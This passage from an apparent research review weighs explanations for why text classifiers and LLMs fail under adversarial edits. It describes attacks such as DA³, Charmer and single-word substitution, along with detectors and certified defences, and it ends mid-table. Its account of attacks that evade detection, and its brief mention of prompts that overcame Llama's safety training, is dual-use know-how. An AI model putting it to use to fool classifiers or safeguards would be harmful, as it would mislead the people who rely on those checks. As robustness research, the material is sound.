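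Cause and effect are also hard to separate here, as they were with maximum softmax probability, because an attack that stops once the answer flips tends to leave the classifier nearly undecided. Training for the task pulls the two classes into separate clusters with the decision boundary between them, so the attacked texts should often land between the clusters, whatever made the edit work. A large distance might therefore reflect only how close a text lies to the boundary. Measuring unaltered reviews on which the classifier is equally unsure would be a useful control, but Nguyen and Luu did not include one.

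One experiment by Nguyen and Luu comes closer to testing the cause. If errors happen because the representation has left the natural region, moving it back should prevent some of them. They had the classifier use the projection $\hat{t}$ instead of $t$. The table shows accuracy on IMDB for the undefended models, for this defence, and for SAFER, an earlier defence that combines the model's predictions on many randomly reworded copies of a text.

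| Model and defence | Unaltered text | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 92.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| BERT, SAFER | 92.3% | 39.1% | 30.7% |
| BERT, projection | 92.2% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa, none | 93.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 93.9% | 47.1% | 40.6% |
| RoBERTa, projection | 93.3% | 66.8% | 51.6% |

Projection prevents many errors without lowering accuracy on ordinary reviews, as the conjecture predicts. But SAFER protects BERT almost as well without using the manifold, so projection may work partly by smoothing out the effect of small changes. BERT-Attack also still succeeded on roughly 63% of the reviews that BERT with projection had classified correctly. The classifier was working only from points inside the approximated region, so errors can occur there too.

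The defence also depended heavily on keeping the clusters separate. When Nguyen and Luu used a generator that can only produce one connected region, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack dropped from 33.7% to 4.3%. A connected region has to include paths between the clusters, which fits the suspicion that adversarial representations mostly lie between the two classes. The simpler generator also reproduced natural representations less accurately, which may explain some of the drop.

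### An attack that stays close to the training data

If distribution shift is necessary for a model to fail, an attack that avoids shift should not work. Wang and colleagues built such an attack, called DA³, after measuring how existing attacks affect Mahalanobis distance and BERT's confidence.

Existing attacks lowered confidence on all four tasks. On MRPC, which asks whether two news sentences mean the same thing, BERT's top probability was above 0.9 for most original pairs and below 0.6 for most pairs altered by BERT-Attack. Mahalanobis distance changed less consistently. Altered texts were clearly further from the training data on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, but showed no clear shift on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, or on RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. The paper describes the shift on MRPC as inconspicuous in the main text but clear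 in the appendix.

DA³ fine-tunes a language model to propose replacement words that fool the classifier without producing these signs. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ and $p_{\text{adv}}$ be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the original and the wrong label for an altered text, and let $z'$ be the text's representation. Training minimises the sum over altered texts of

$$\frac{e^{p_{\text{orig}}}}{e^{p_{\text{orig}}} + e^{p_{\text{adv}}}} + \log \sqrt{(z'-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z'-\mu)}$$

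The left-hand term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The right-hand term is the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance, so it falls as the text moves closer to the training data. The attack then replaces words in order of importance until the classifier's answer changes or 40% of the text has been altered.

Wang and colleagues ran two detectors on the results, one that flags low confidence and one that flags high Mahalanobis distance. They set the thresholds strictly enough to leave most unaltered texts unflagged. The table shows their figures for DA³ against BERT.

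| Task | Attack success rate | Successes flagged by confidence | Successes flagged by distance | Success rate without those flagged by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.2% | 29.7% | 2.7% | 75.1% |
| CoLA | 96.6% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 93.3% |
| RTE | 98.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 86.1% |
| MRPC | 99.2% | 24.5% | 5.9% | 93.3% |

On MRPC, DA³ made BERT misclassify 93.3% of the examples without crossing the distance threshold. BERT can therefore fail on texts that are, by this measure, no further from its training data than many ordinary texts. This is evidence against the claim that failure requires a large shift, but a shift below the threshold could still contribute.

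The result is less impressive because the detector missed most of the older attacks. On SST-2, where the shift was clearest, it flagged about 3% of TextFooler's successes and 6% of BERT-Attack's. These low rates are compatible with a shift, since a group of texts can move away from the training data on average while almost all of them stay below a strict threshold. The main exception was A2T, which uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace. The detector flagged 71% of its successes on SST-2, although A2T changed only 11.1% of the words, compared with 17.6% for TextFooler. The larger edits therefore did not move the texts furthest. On RoBERTa, however, the detector flagged only about 2% of A2T's successes on the same task.

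Wang and colleagues also trained versions of DA³ without the distance term. If attacks worked by moving texts away from the training data, adding the term should have made DA³ much less successful. The term lowered the success rate from 83.1% to 77.2% on SST-2 but raised it from 98.0% to 99.2% on MRPC. However, it changed the share of flagged texts very little, from 2.8% to 2.7% on SST-2 and from 8.0% to 5.9% on MRPC, so the comparison is a weak test of how much distribution shift contributes to the attack's success.

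Not all of these successes are genuine adversarial examples. In one CoLA case, DA³ changed "The car was driven by John to Maine" to "The car was amounted by John to Maine", and the paper counts BERT's new answer, "unacceptable", as an error even though it is correct. The CoLA figures probably overstate how often the attack works. The problem seems smaller on SST-2, where three human judges labelled 68% of a sample of altered sentences correctly, against 74% of the originals.

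### What distance-based detectors catch and miss

Researchers have tested distance from the training data more widely as a way to detect attacks, which gives a rough idea of how often adversarial texts are unusual inside the model. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* compares detectors on nine attacks against BERT and RoBERTa, using SST-2, IMDB and AG News. The area under the curve was about 89 to 90 for Mahalanobis distance, compared with 76 to 78 for a detector based on the probability that GPT-2, an older general-purpose language model, assigns to the text. The classifier's internal representations therefore carried more information about these attacks than the surface wording did, at least as measured by GPT-2.

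Even at a score of 90, adversarial and ordinary texts overlap considerably. To catch 90% of the attacks, the Mahalanobis detector also flagged between 32% and 50% of unaltered texts, depending on the model and the layer. A detector based on a different measure of how central a point is in the training data lowered this to about 30%. The rate also varied widely around the average. On SST-2, catching 90% of the attacks meant flagging fewer than 10% of unaltered texts for a version of TextFooler with stricter limits, but more than 70% for an attack that introduces typos.

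Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, found that a detector does better if it learns from examples of attacks. They trained a simple linear classifier to separate original from adversarial texts using the model's final representation. Its F1 scores on five datasets ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, against 0.75 to 0.78 for Mahalanobis distance. A detector that flags every text scores 0.67 if half the texts are adversarial. Both detectors also did better on larger edits. On a set of Twitter messages, increasing the number of changed words from three to six raised the F1 score from 0.73 to 0.77 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.80 to 0.84 for the linear classifier.

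Raina and Gales also ranked the directions in the representation space by how much ordinary texts vary along them, to see where the signs of an attack appear. The classifier's accuracy on the Twitter messages depended mainly on the first few directions, but the detector worked best with roughly the fifth to the tenth. This partly answers the worry about Nguyen and Luu's test, because a text that had merely moved towards the decision boundary should differ mostly in the directions that determine the classifier's answer. But it also suggests that much of the detectable shift is a side effect, since a change in directions the classifier hardly uses is unlikely to be what misleads it.

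Raina and Gales's other main result points the opposite way from DA³. When they barred an attack from using any substitution that the trained detector would flag, the share of correct answers it could overturn fell from 70% to 19% on IMDB and from 65% to 16% on AG News. Most successful edits of this kind therefore left a detectable trace. However, the detector was trained to recognize earlier attacks, not to measure distance from the training data. The restriction also left the attack with fewer words to choose from, which complicates the result, as it did when Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks by word frequency.

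Zhang and colleagues detect adversarial text without measuring distances. Their detector hides words in the text, and a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, replaces them with plausible ones. A classifier then uses the resulting change to judge whether the text was adversarial. The detector was 98.4% accurate on AG News, 96.7% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2. They interpret the procedure as pulling the text back to the natural region, but like the frequency-based detector, it may work simply by undoing the edit.

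### Measuring shift with sparse autoencoders

These experiments concern small classifiers, whose task-specific training data researchers can examine directly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that also works on large language models. The measure uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

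For Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, the internal vector $x$ for each token has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 65,536 features. The autoencoder computes how strongly each feature is active, $z$, and then reconstructs the vector as $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

Here $W$, $b$ and $D$ are quantities that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

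$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe typical vectors with few features. An unusual vector should need more features, or the autoencoder should reconstruct it badly. Suresh and colleagues combine both signs in what they call the energy score:

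$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active in that data. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. With natural logarithms, the weight is 4.6 for a feature that is active 1% of the time, 2.2 at 10%, and zero at 50%.

It is hard to say what is out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the internet, so Suresh and colleagues began with a model whose training data they controlled. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 with almost no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split into tokens. They then put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring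 letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitalisation.

The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The mean energy score was 527.9 for the original stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. With typos in only 20% of words, the energy score separated altered from original stories with an area under the curve of 81.5, compared with 76.2 for Mahalanobis distance. The two scores were almost uncorrelated at that rate.

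By the energy score, a text can be far from the training distribution without having been edited. Unaltered passages of Shakespeare averaged 600.4, higher than the stories in which half the words were misspelled, and modern poetry averaged 558.0.

### Typos and accuracy in large language models

Suresh and colleagues tested whether such shifts accompany wrong answers by introducing typos into MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They altered only the questions, leaving the instructions and all numerals intact, and averaged the results over five random sets of typos.

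| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

The drops in accuracy are large for such a small edit. GPT-5-thinking-nano writes out its reasoning before it answers, and most of that reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. Accuracy fell less on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training, so some of the loss may come from disrupted recall of memorised questions.

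Suresh and colleagues could examine the internal vectors of only one of the three models, Llama, in which more typos also activated more features. They conclude that typos push the model's activity away from the region it learned in training, and that the extra features distract it. The edit-size hypothesis fits the same numbers equally well. They produced the shift by misspelling a larger share of the words, so edit size and shift rose together and the comparison can't separate their effects.

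The loss of accuracy was not proportional to edit size, however. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of words had typos, but only another 6.1 points as the share rose from 5% to 75%. This would favour shift only if most of the shift also occurred in the first 5%, but in the small story model the number of active features rose steadily. Llama's results are also hard to explain by shift. On the TinyStories texts, its energy scores with and without typos overlapped more than the small model's did, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to the many typos that were probably in Llama's training data. Yet a few typos lowered its MMLU accuracy by almost 16 points.

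One of their experiments held the typo rate fixed. They sorted misspelled stories with the same share of typos into ten groups by energy score, trained a separate copy of the small model on each group, and tested how well each copy predicted other misspelled text. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile had a prediction error more than 3% lower than that of the copy trained on the lowest-scoring group. So texts with equally large edits differed in how much the model learned from them, and the energy score captured some of that difference. But the experiment measured the benefit of training, not whether the model had made more mistakes on the high-scoring stories. In a similar experiment on Llama, the benefit was very small.

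Suresh and colleagues also report that adversarial prompts that overcame Llama's safety training activated more of certain features than prompts that failed, but they had selected those features for their correlation with success.

In their last experiment, they tried to repair the effect of a shift. They used Spoken-SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that a speech recogniser has transcribed with errors. On 5,000 pairs of noisy transcripts and correct passages, they trained a small add-on to Llama that moved its feature activity on the noisy transcripts towards the average for the clean passages. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the noisy transcripts, almost as high as the original model's 60.0% on clean text.

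The add-on raised exact matches on clean passages from 60.0% to 67.9%, although these had no shift to undo. If it worked by undoing the shift, it should have helped much less on clean passages than on noisy ones. But the gap between the two only narrowed from 10.5 points to 9.6, so about nine-tenths of the damage from the transcription errors remained. Most of the improvement must have come from something that helps on both kinds of text, such as learning to give answers in the expected form.

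## The case for edit size

Edit size can be measured with only the original and altered texts and a way of counting edits, whereas measures of distribution shift require training data or a model. Many researchers who study attacks therefore count the edits needed to change a model's answer, without reference to its training data.

### Robustness within an edit budget

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, define robustness in this way. Let $S$ be a text and $k$ a number of edits. The texts within Levenshtein distance $k$ of $S$, counted in characters, form the set

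$$\mathcal{S}_k(S) = \{\,S' : d_{\text{lev}}(S, S') \leq k\,\}$$

A model $f$ is $k$-robust at $S$ if $f(S') = f(S)$ for every string $S'$ within $k$ edits of $S$, where $k$ is the attacker's edit budget. "Helo" and "Hallo" are each one edit away from "Hello", so a model that is 1-robust at "Hello" must give all three the same answer.

The definition is exact, so two laboratories that test the same model with the same $k$ are testing the same property. Attacks that rely on similarity scores lack this advantage because each has its own filter and threshold. A small edit budget also tends to preserve meaning, since readers usually recognise a word with one wrong letter.

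There are exceptions. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, point out that a sentence on the border between two sentiments may cross it after a small change, and a model would then be right to change its answer. Instead of setting a limit on the edit, they divide the change in the output by the change in the input:

$$\beta = \frac{D_{\text{out}}(f(x), f(x'))}{D_{\text{in}}(x, x')}$$

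They then compare this ratio, the adversarial gain, with its usual value for pairs of unaltered texts. For a convolutional network that classified film reviews, the ratio averaged 0.018 label changes per differing word between ordinary reviews and 0.241 under attack, about 13 times as high. The network under attack was therefore far more sensitive to each word than ordinary differences between reviews would suggest.

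### Proving that no small edit works

Finding one failure is enough to show that a model is not $k$-robust, but an attack that finds none does not prove that it is, because a better search might still succeed. Some researchers therefore look for a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no text within the budget changes the answer.

Testing every text is rarely practical. The average SST-2 sentence has about 106 characters, and the dataset uses an alphabet of 55 characters. An upper bound derived by Abad Rocamora and colleagues gives at most about 12,000 texts within one edit of such a sentence and about 145 million within two.

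Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this enumeration for convolutional networks that read text character by character. They start from the margin $g$, the amount by which the correct class outscores a rival. From the network's weights, they calculate a number $G$ such that one character edit can change the margin by at most $G$. The rival then can't overtake the correct class within

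$$k^{\star} = \left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.5 and $G = 1$, two edits are safe. The smallest $k^{\star}$ over all rival classes is the text's certified radius. Calculating it takes a single run of the network, whereas an earlier method could need tens of thousands.

On AG News, the method certified 38.80% of texts as both correctly classified and safe from any single edit, and 13.93% as safe from any two. These are lower limits because the calculation assumes that every layer amplifies an edit as much as possible. Many texts without a certificate may still be safe.

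For larger models, researchers mostly use randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the method guarantees with high statistical confidence that a small edit can't change the result. *AdaptDel* (2025) alters the copies by deleting parts of the text at an adjustable rate, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, with synonym substitution as a main concern.

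Smoothing takes a lot of compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses about 2,000 model runs per text as its baseline and offers certificates for insertions that take less compute. It builds on an edit-distance certificate in which substitutions are the worst case, so the guarantee is weaker against three substitutions than against three insertions. Edits of equal size are therefore not always equivalent, even in the theory of edit budgets.

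### Why failure must rise with the budget

Every text within one edit of the original is also within two edits of it. Let $W_k$ be the share of texts for which at least one failure exists within $k$ edits. Then

$$\mathcal{S}_k(S) \subseteq \mathcal{S}_{k+1}(S) \quad \Rightarrow \quad W_k \leq W_{k+1}$$

For any model, whatever causes its errors, a graph of worst-case failure against maximum edit size can stay flat or rise but never fall. A rise therefore follows partly from the definition of worst-case failure, and it does not show which edits of a given size cause errors.

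The number of candidates also grows very quickly. Suppose a text has 16 words and each has 10 synonyms. Changing one word gives $16 \times 10 = 160$ candidate texts. Changing exactly two gives $120 \times 100 = 12{,}000$, because there are 120 ways to choose two words and 100 ways to replace them. Suppose also that each candidate independently has a 0.001 probability of fooling the model. The chance that at least one failure exists is then

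$$1 - 0.999^{160} \approx 15\%$$

within one edit, and

$$1 - 0.999^{12{,}160} > 99.99\%$$

within two. The worst case goes from unlikely to almost certain, although a two-word edit is no more harmful than a one-word edit. The worst case would rise even if larger edits were safer. If each two-word candidate had only a 0.0001 probability of fooling the model, the chance of a failure within two edits would still be about 74%.

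Real failures are not independent. A review that the model classifies with little confidence may have hundreds of harmful edits while another has none, and a word that causes an error in one combination will often cause errors in others. Both kinds of clustering make the rise slower than in this example. To find out whether larger edits do more harm, researchers should test randomly chosen edits of each size, because the average failure rate of random edits can fall as edits get larger.

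### Attacks that change single characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the edit budget directly in an attack called Charmer, which needs only the model's outputs. They tested it on BERT, RoBERTa and two general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters each.

1. List the positions. A text of $n$ characters has $2n+1$ of them, counting each character and each gap before, between and after the characters.
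2. Rank the positions. The program puts a space in each position in turn, measures how far the model moves towards a wrong answer, and keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. Try every character in the dataset's alphabet at those positions, as well as deletions, and keep the most damaging result.
4. Stop if the answer has changed. Otherwise, start again from the edited text, up to a limit of ten edits, or twenty for the longer AG News texts.

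One sentence called a film "a charming and often affecting journey". BERT changed its classification from positive to negative when Charmer turned "charming" into "%harming".

With one edit, Charmer fooled BERT on 64.0% of the SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly. With up to ten edits, it fooled BERT on all of them. Where one edit was not enough, Charmer needed about 2.3 edits on average. Allowing more edits helped the attacker, but it also raised the number of possible texts from thousands to many millions, so the higher success rate does not show that the second edit did more harm than the first.

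The table compares Charmer with TextFooler. On Llama, Charmer used a faster version that examines fewer positions.

| Model and task | Charmer: success | Charmer: average characters edited | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: average characters edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 100.0% | 1.5 | 95.2% | 17.2 |
| BERT, AG News | 98.5% | 3.7 | 79.0% | 53.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, SST-2 | 95.5% | 2.6 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
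| Llama 2-Chat 7B, RTE | 97.1% | 1.7 | 86.4% | 8.9 |

TextFooler made much larger edits and succeeded less often, so differences in edit size between attacks do not predict which attack works better. The Llama results also confirm that searching against the model itself matters. TextFooler succeeded on 85.8% of SST-2 sentences here, compared with the 23.8% that Wang and colleagues found when they gave a similar Llama model texts made to fool BERT.

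Two other experiments show how much the kind of edit matters. The first tested a defence that replaces each word with a code shared by similarly spelled words. Earlier tests of this defence had restricted the attacker in five ways, for example by protecting the first and last letters of each word. Under those restrictions, Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of SST-2 sentences. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed only the rule limiting edits to lowercase English letters, the success rate rose to 98.09%. The budget was the same, but the attack could now use punctuation and spaces, and the defence handled split words such as "asto nding" badly.

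In the second experiment, BERT was trained to resist word substitutions. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.2% to 71.4%, but Charmer's success rate with one-character edits rose slightly, from 64.0% to 67.3%. If edit size were all that mattered, training that helped BERT resist large edits should also have helped it resist small ones.

### Random typos in larger models

Studies that use random typos avoid the problem of the growing search, because nobody picks the most damaging version. The broadest is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests covering school science, mathematics, logic and other academic subjects. It tested open models and two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning.

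In the typo condition, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo. Another condition inserted runs of one to ten spaces at random points in the text. Two others added characters to each end of the prompt, five quotation marks in one and five spaces in the other. The table shows average accuracy on the original questions and the percentage points lost in each condition, where a negative number is a gain.

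| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks at the ends | Spaces at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 3.6 |

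Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of edits for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos. This is better evidence for edit size than a rising attack success rate, because the average effect of random edits did not have to grow as the number of edits increased. Lost information probably explains little of the damage at the default setting. An AI judge compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found only five that had lost something needed for the answer. The alterations included typos and three other kinds of word-level change.

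However, edit size and distribution shift rose together, as they did in the typo experiments by Suresh and colleagues, so the results don't separate their effects. In those experiments, accuracy did not fall in proportion to the number of typos.

Padding the ends of the prompt gives a cleaner comparison, because the number and position of the added characters stay the same. Ten quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points, while ten spaces didn't lower it. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points with quotation marks and 3.6 with spaces. Edit size alone can't explain these differences, or why adding more spaces or line breaks had an irregular effect when adding more typos steadily lowered scores.

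Other tests from 2026 find that the effect of typos depends on the task and the model:

- *LANTERN* (2026) reports that higher typo rates consistently lowered the accuracy of small open models on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a harder set of science questions.
- *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied typos at a 20% character rate to a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model changed 28% of its answers on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but at most 3% on descriptions of medical cases, which often contained several clues to the same answer. On a combined set of tasks, the share of changed answers was 16.0% for this model and 6.0% for one with 9 billion parameters.
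- *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at recognising what a user wants. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, yet it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model of the same size.

Small edits can still lower a model's accuracy when it writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but a modest rate of swapped-letter typos reduced it to 70%. Romanou and colleagues found that the most damaging word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without written reasoning and still lowered it by 2.4 points with it.

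### When one word is enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that one-word edits often succeed. Such edits should rarely succeed if a model's failure depended mainly on how much of the text had changed. Among TextFooler's successful attacks against BERT on film reviews, 49.2% changed only one word. The share was 66.2% for CLARE, which uses a language model to propose its edits.

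They then measured what each word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 could do. For a word $w$, they put $w$ in place of each word of a correctly classified text in turn, and checked whether any of the results changed the answer. The share of texts for which this happened is the word's flip capability, $\kappa(w)$. Averaging over the vocabulary $V$ gives a measure of robustness to one-word changes:

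$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

The value of $\rho$ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on film reviews, so an average word could flip 9.1% and 16.2% of texts. The most harmful 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%. Every edit in this comparison changed one word, so the number of words changed can't explain the differences. Some of the differences may come from changes in meaning, because $\kappa$ also counts flips in which the new word changes the correct answer.

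These figures also give a rough check on the search-size example. AG News texts average 43 words, so each vocabulary word could be substituted at about 43 positions. If the effects of these replacements were independent, a 9.1% chance of at least one flip would mean that about 0.2% of individual replacements changed the answer, twice the rate assumed in the example. A large search can therefore find many failures even when a typical replacement doesn't change the answer.

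To turn this weakness into an attack, Xu and colleagues tried the 50 words with the highest flip capability in every position, then chose among the successes by fluency and similarity to the original. They counted only results with a similarity score above 0.8. Across four datasets and two models, BERT and the smaller distilBERT, the attack succeeded at least 73% of the time, and more than 80% of the time in seven of the eight combinations. In four of the eight, it beat the best attack that could change several words. The attack repeatedly inserted "online" into business news, which the classifier then labelled as technology news.

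Training on one-word changes reduced the success rate of the one-word attack on BERT from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG News. In 20 of 24 comparisons, it also lowered the success rates of three attacks that could change more than one word. Much of the weakness those attacks exploit may therefore be a weakness to single-word changes. A large edit is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure, since one-word changes can cause it and models sometimes keep their answers after researchers delete most of a prompt.

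A defender of the edit-budget view can reply that one-word failures are the kind the definition should catch. If an attacker rewrites half a review, the model's changed answer may be reasonable, but a change after one edited word or character is much harder to excuse. This is a good argument for using edit size to judge how serious a failure is, but it does not show that edit size causes the failure.

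The reply also depends on small edits preserving the correct answer. They do so more often than larger edits, but not always. Human judges found that the one-word attack preserved the original label in 87% of AG News examples and 93% of film reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler, which could change several words.

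## The case for change of meaning

Distribution shift and edit size are both explanations of why a model's answer becomes wrong after an edit. Some researchers think the new answer often isn't wrong, because the edit changed the meaning of the text. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, for example, the model is right to change its answer. On this view, many published adversarial examples changed the correct answer or left the text too garbled to have one. These researchers think the genuine failures depend on which words changed and what they contributed to the meaning, not on how many changed or how rare the new ones are.

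### Synonyms that change the meaning

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give, but some of its output seems to change the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) quotes a review that called a film a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the new version negative.

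Attacks make such swaps because they ignore a word's sense in context. In "I highly recommend it", the only WordNet synonym for "recommend" in the right sense is "commend". WordNet also lists "urge", but for the sense of "advise", as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news items to fool BERT. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense of the word. An automatic tool assigned the senses, and WordNet draws fine distinctions, so readers might accept some of the mismatches. Attacks that take candidates from word representations or from BERT's predictions have even fewer synonyms to choose from. Among 30 candidates from the kind of word representations that TextFooler uses, about one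 on average was a WordNet synonym in any sense.

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether individual word swaps by four attacks on BERT preserved the meaning. For each attack, the workers saw 100 short passages with the changed word highlighted and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of the swaps by TextFooler, 13% by PWWS, 7% by BERT-Attack and 3% by BAE.

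Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap preserves the meaning. If $v$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i$$

With $v = 0.24$, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid and a two-word attack about 6%. The estimated share of valid attacks was around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore conclude that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning.

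This estimate extrapolates from single swaps and treats the swaps in a text as independent. If some texts have mostly good swaps and others mostly bad ones, more attacks are valid than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where the swaps in each text are either all good or all bad, roughly 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues instead expect fewer valid attacks than the formula implies, because several changes that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together.

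More importantly, an edit can change the meaning of a phrase without changing the correct answer. Replacing "film" with "documentary" changes what a review is about, but not whether the reviewer liked it. If the model then gets the sentiment wrong, the text is still an adversarial example by the usual definition. The range of 96% to 99% therefore overstates how many of these attacks failed to produce adversarial examples.

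### What readers make of altered texts

A survey that asked readers about the label as well as the meaning gave a much milder result. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 adults, about half through a crowdsourcing platform. The texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words. Nine word-substitution attacks had altered the reviews, and the altered versions had fooled DistilBERT.

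Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order. For each one, they chose a positive or negative label, rated its clarity, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered reviews and, knowing how many words had changed, tried to pick them out. Finally, they compared those four reviews with the originals.

Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, which was not significantly different from unaltered text, but only 55.4% for BAE and for CLARE, which is close to guessing. BAE and CLARE choose replacement words that fit the context, so they can reverse a review's meaning by replacing "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits most of the same contexts.

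By this test, most of TextFooler's successes against DistilBERT were genuine errors, but Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of its successes against BERT preserved the meaning. The two studies used different models and partly different texts, but their results probably differ mainly because they asked different questions. Participants in the survey also rated how well altered reviews preserved the original meaning, and gave them an average of only 2.1 out of 4. They evidently saw changes in meaning that did not affect their choice of label.

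Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether edit size affected how readers judged the texts. They selected altered texts as evenly as they could across eight bands, from under 5% of words changed to 40%. The share of changed words had no significant correlation with whether readers kept the original label. But the more words an attack had changed, the more often readers suspected that a computer had altered the text, and the less clear they found it. Overall, they suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones.

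This weakens the argument that a small edit budget preserves the correct answer, at least for word substitutions. Replacing one word can change a review's meaning more than replacing a dozen others. However, the analysis pools nine attacks. BAE and CLARE often changed the label, and if they also tended to change fewer words than the others, pooling them could hide a real effect of edit size within each attack. The survey also cannot show whether edit size affects the model, because every altered text in it had already fooled DistilBERT.

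### Success rates under stricter limits

If many successes depend on changes in meaning, attacks that must preserve meaning should succeed less often. Morris and colleagues tested this by tightening TextFooler's limits. They first asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether its edits preserved the meaning, and set 4 ("agree") as the standard. The edits averaged 3.28. A grammar checker also found new errors in an average of 38% of TextFooler's altered texts across five datasets, including errors that people almost never make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

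They then built a stricter version. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentence, and it rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. They had chosen the two thresholds from human ratings. The table shows the results for BERT. People did not rate the last two datasets, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

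| Dataset | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, stricter attack |
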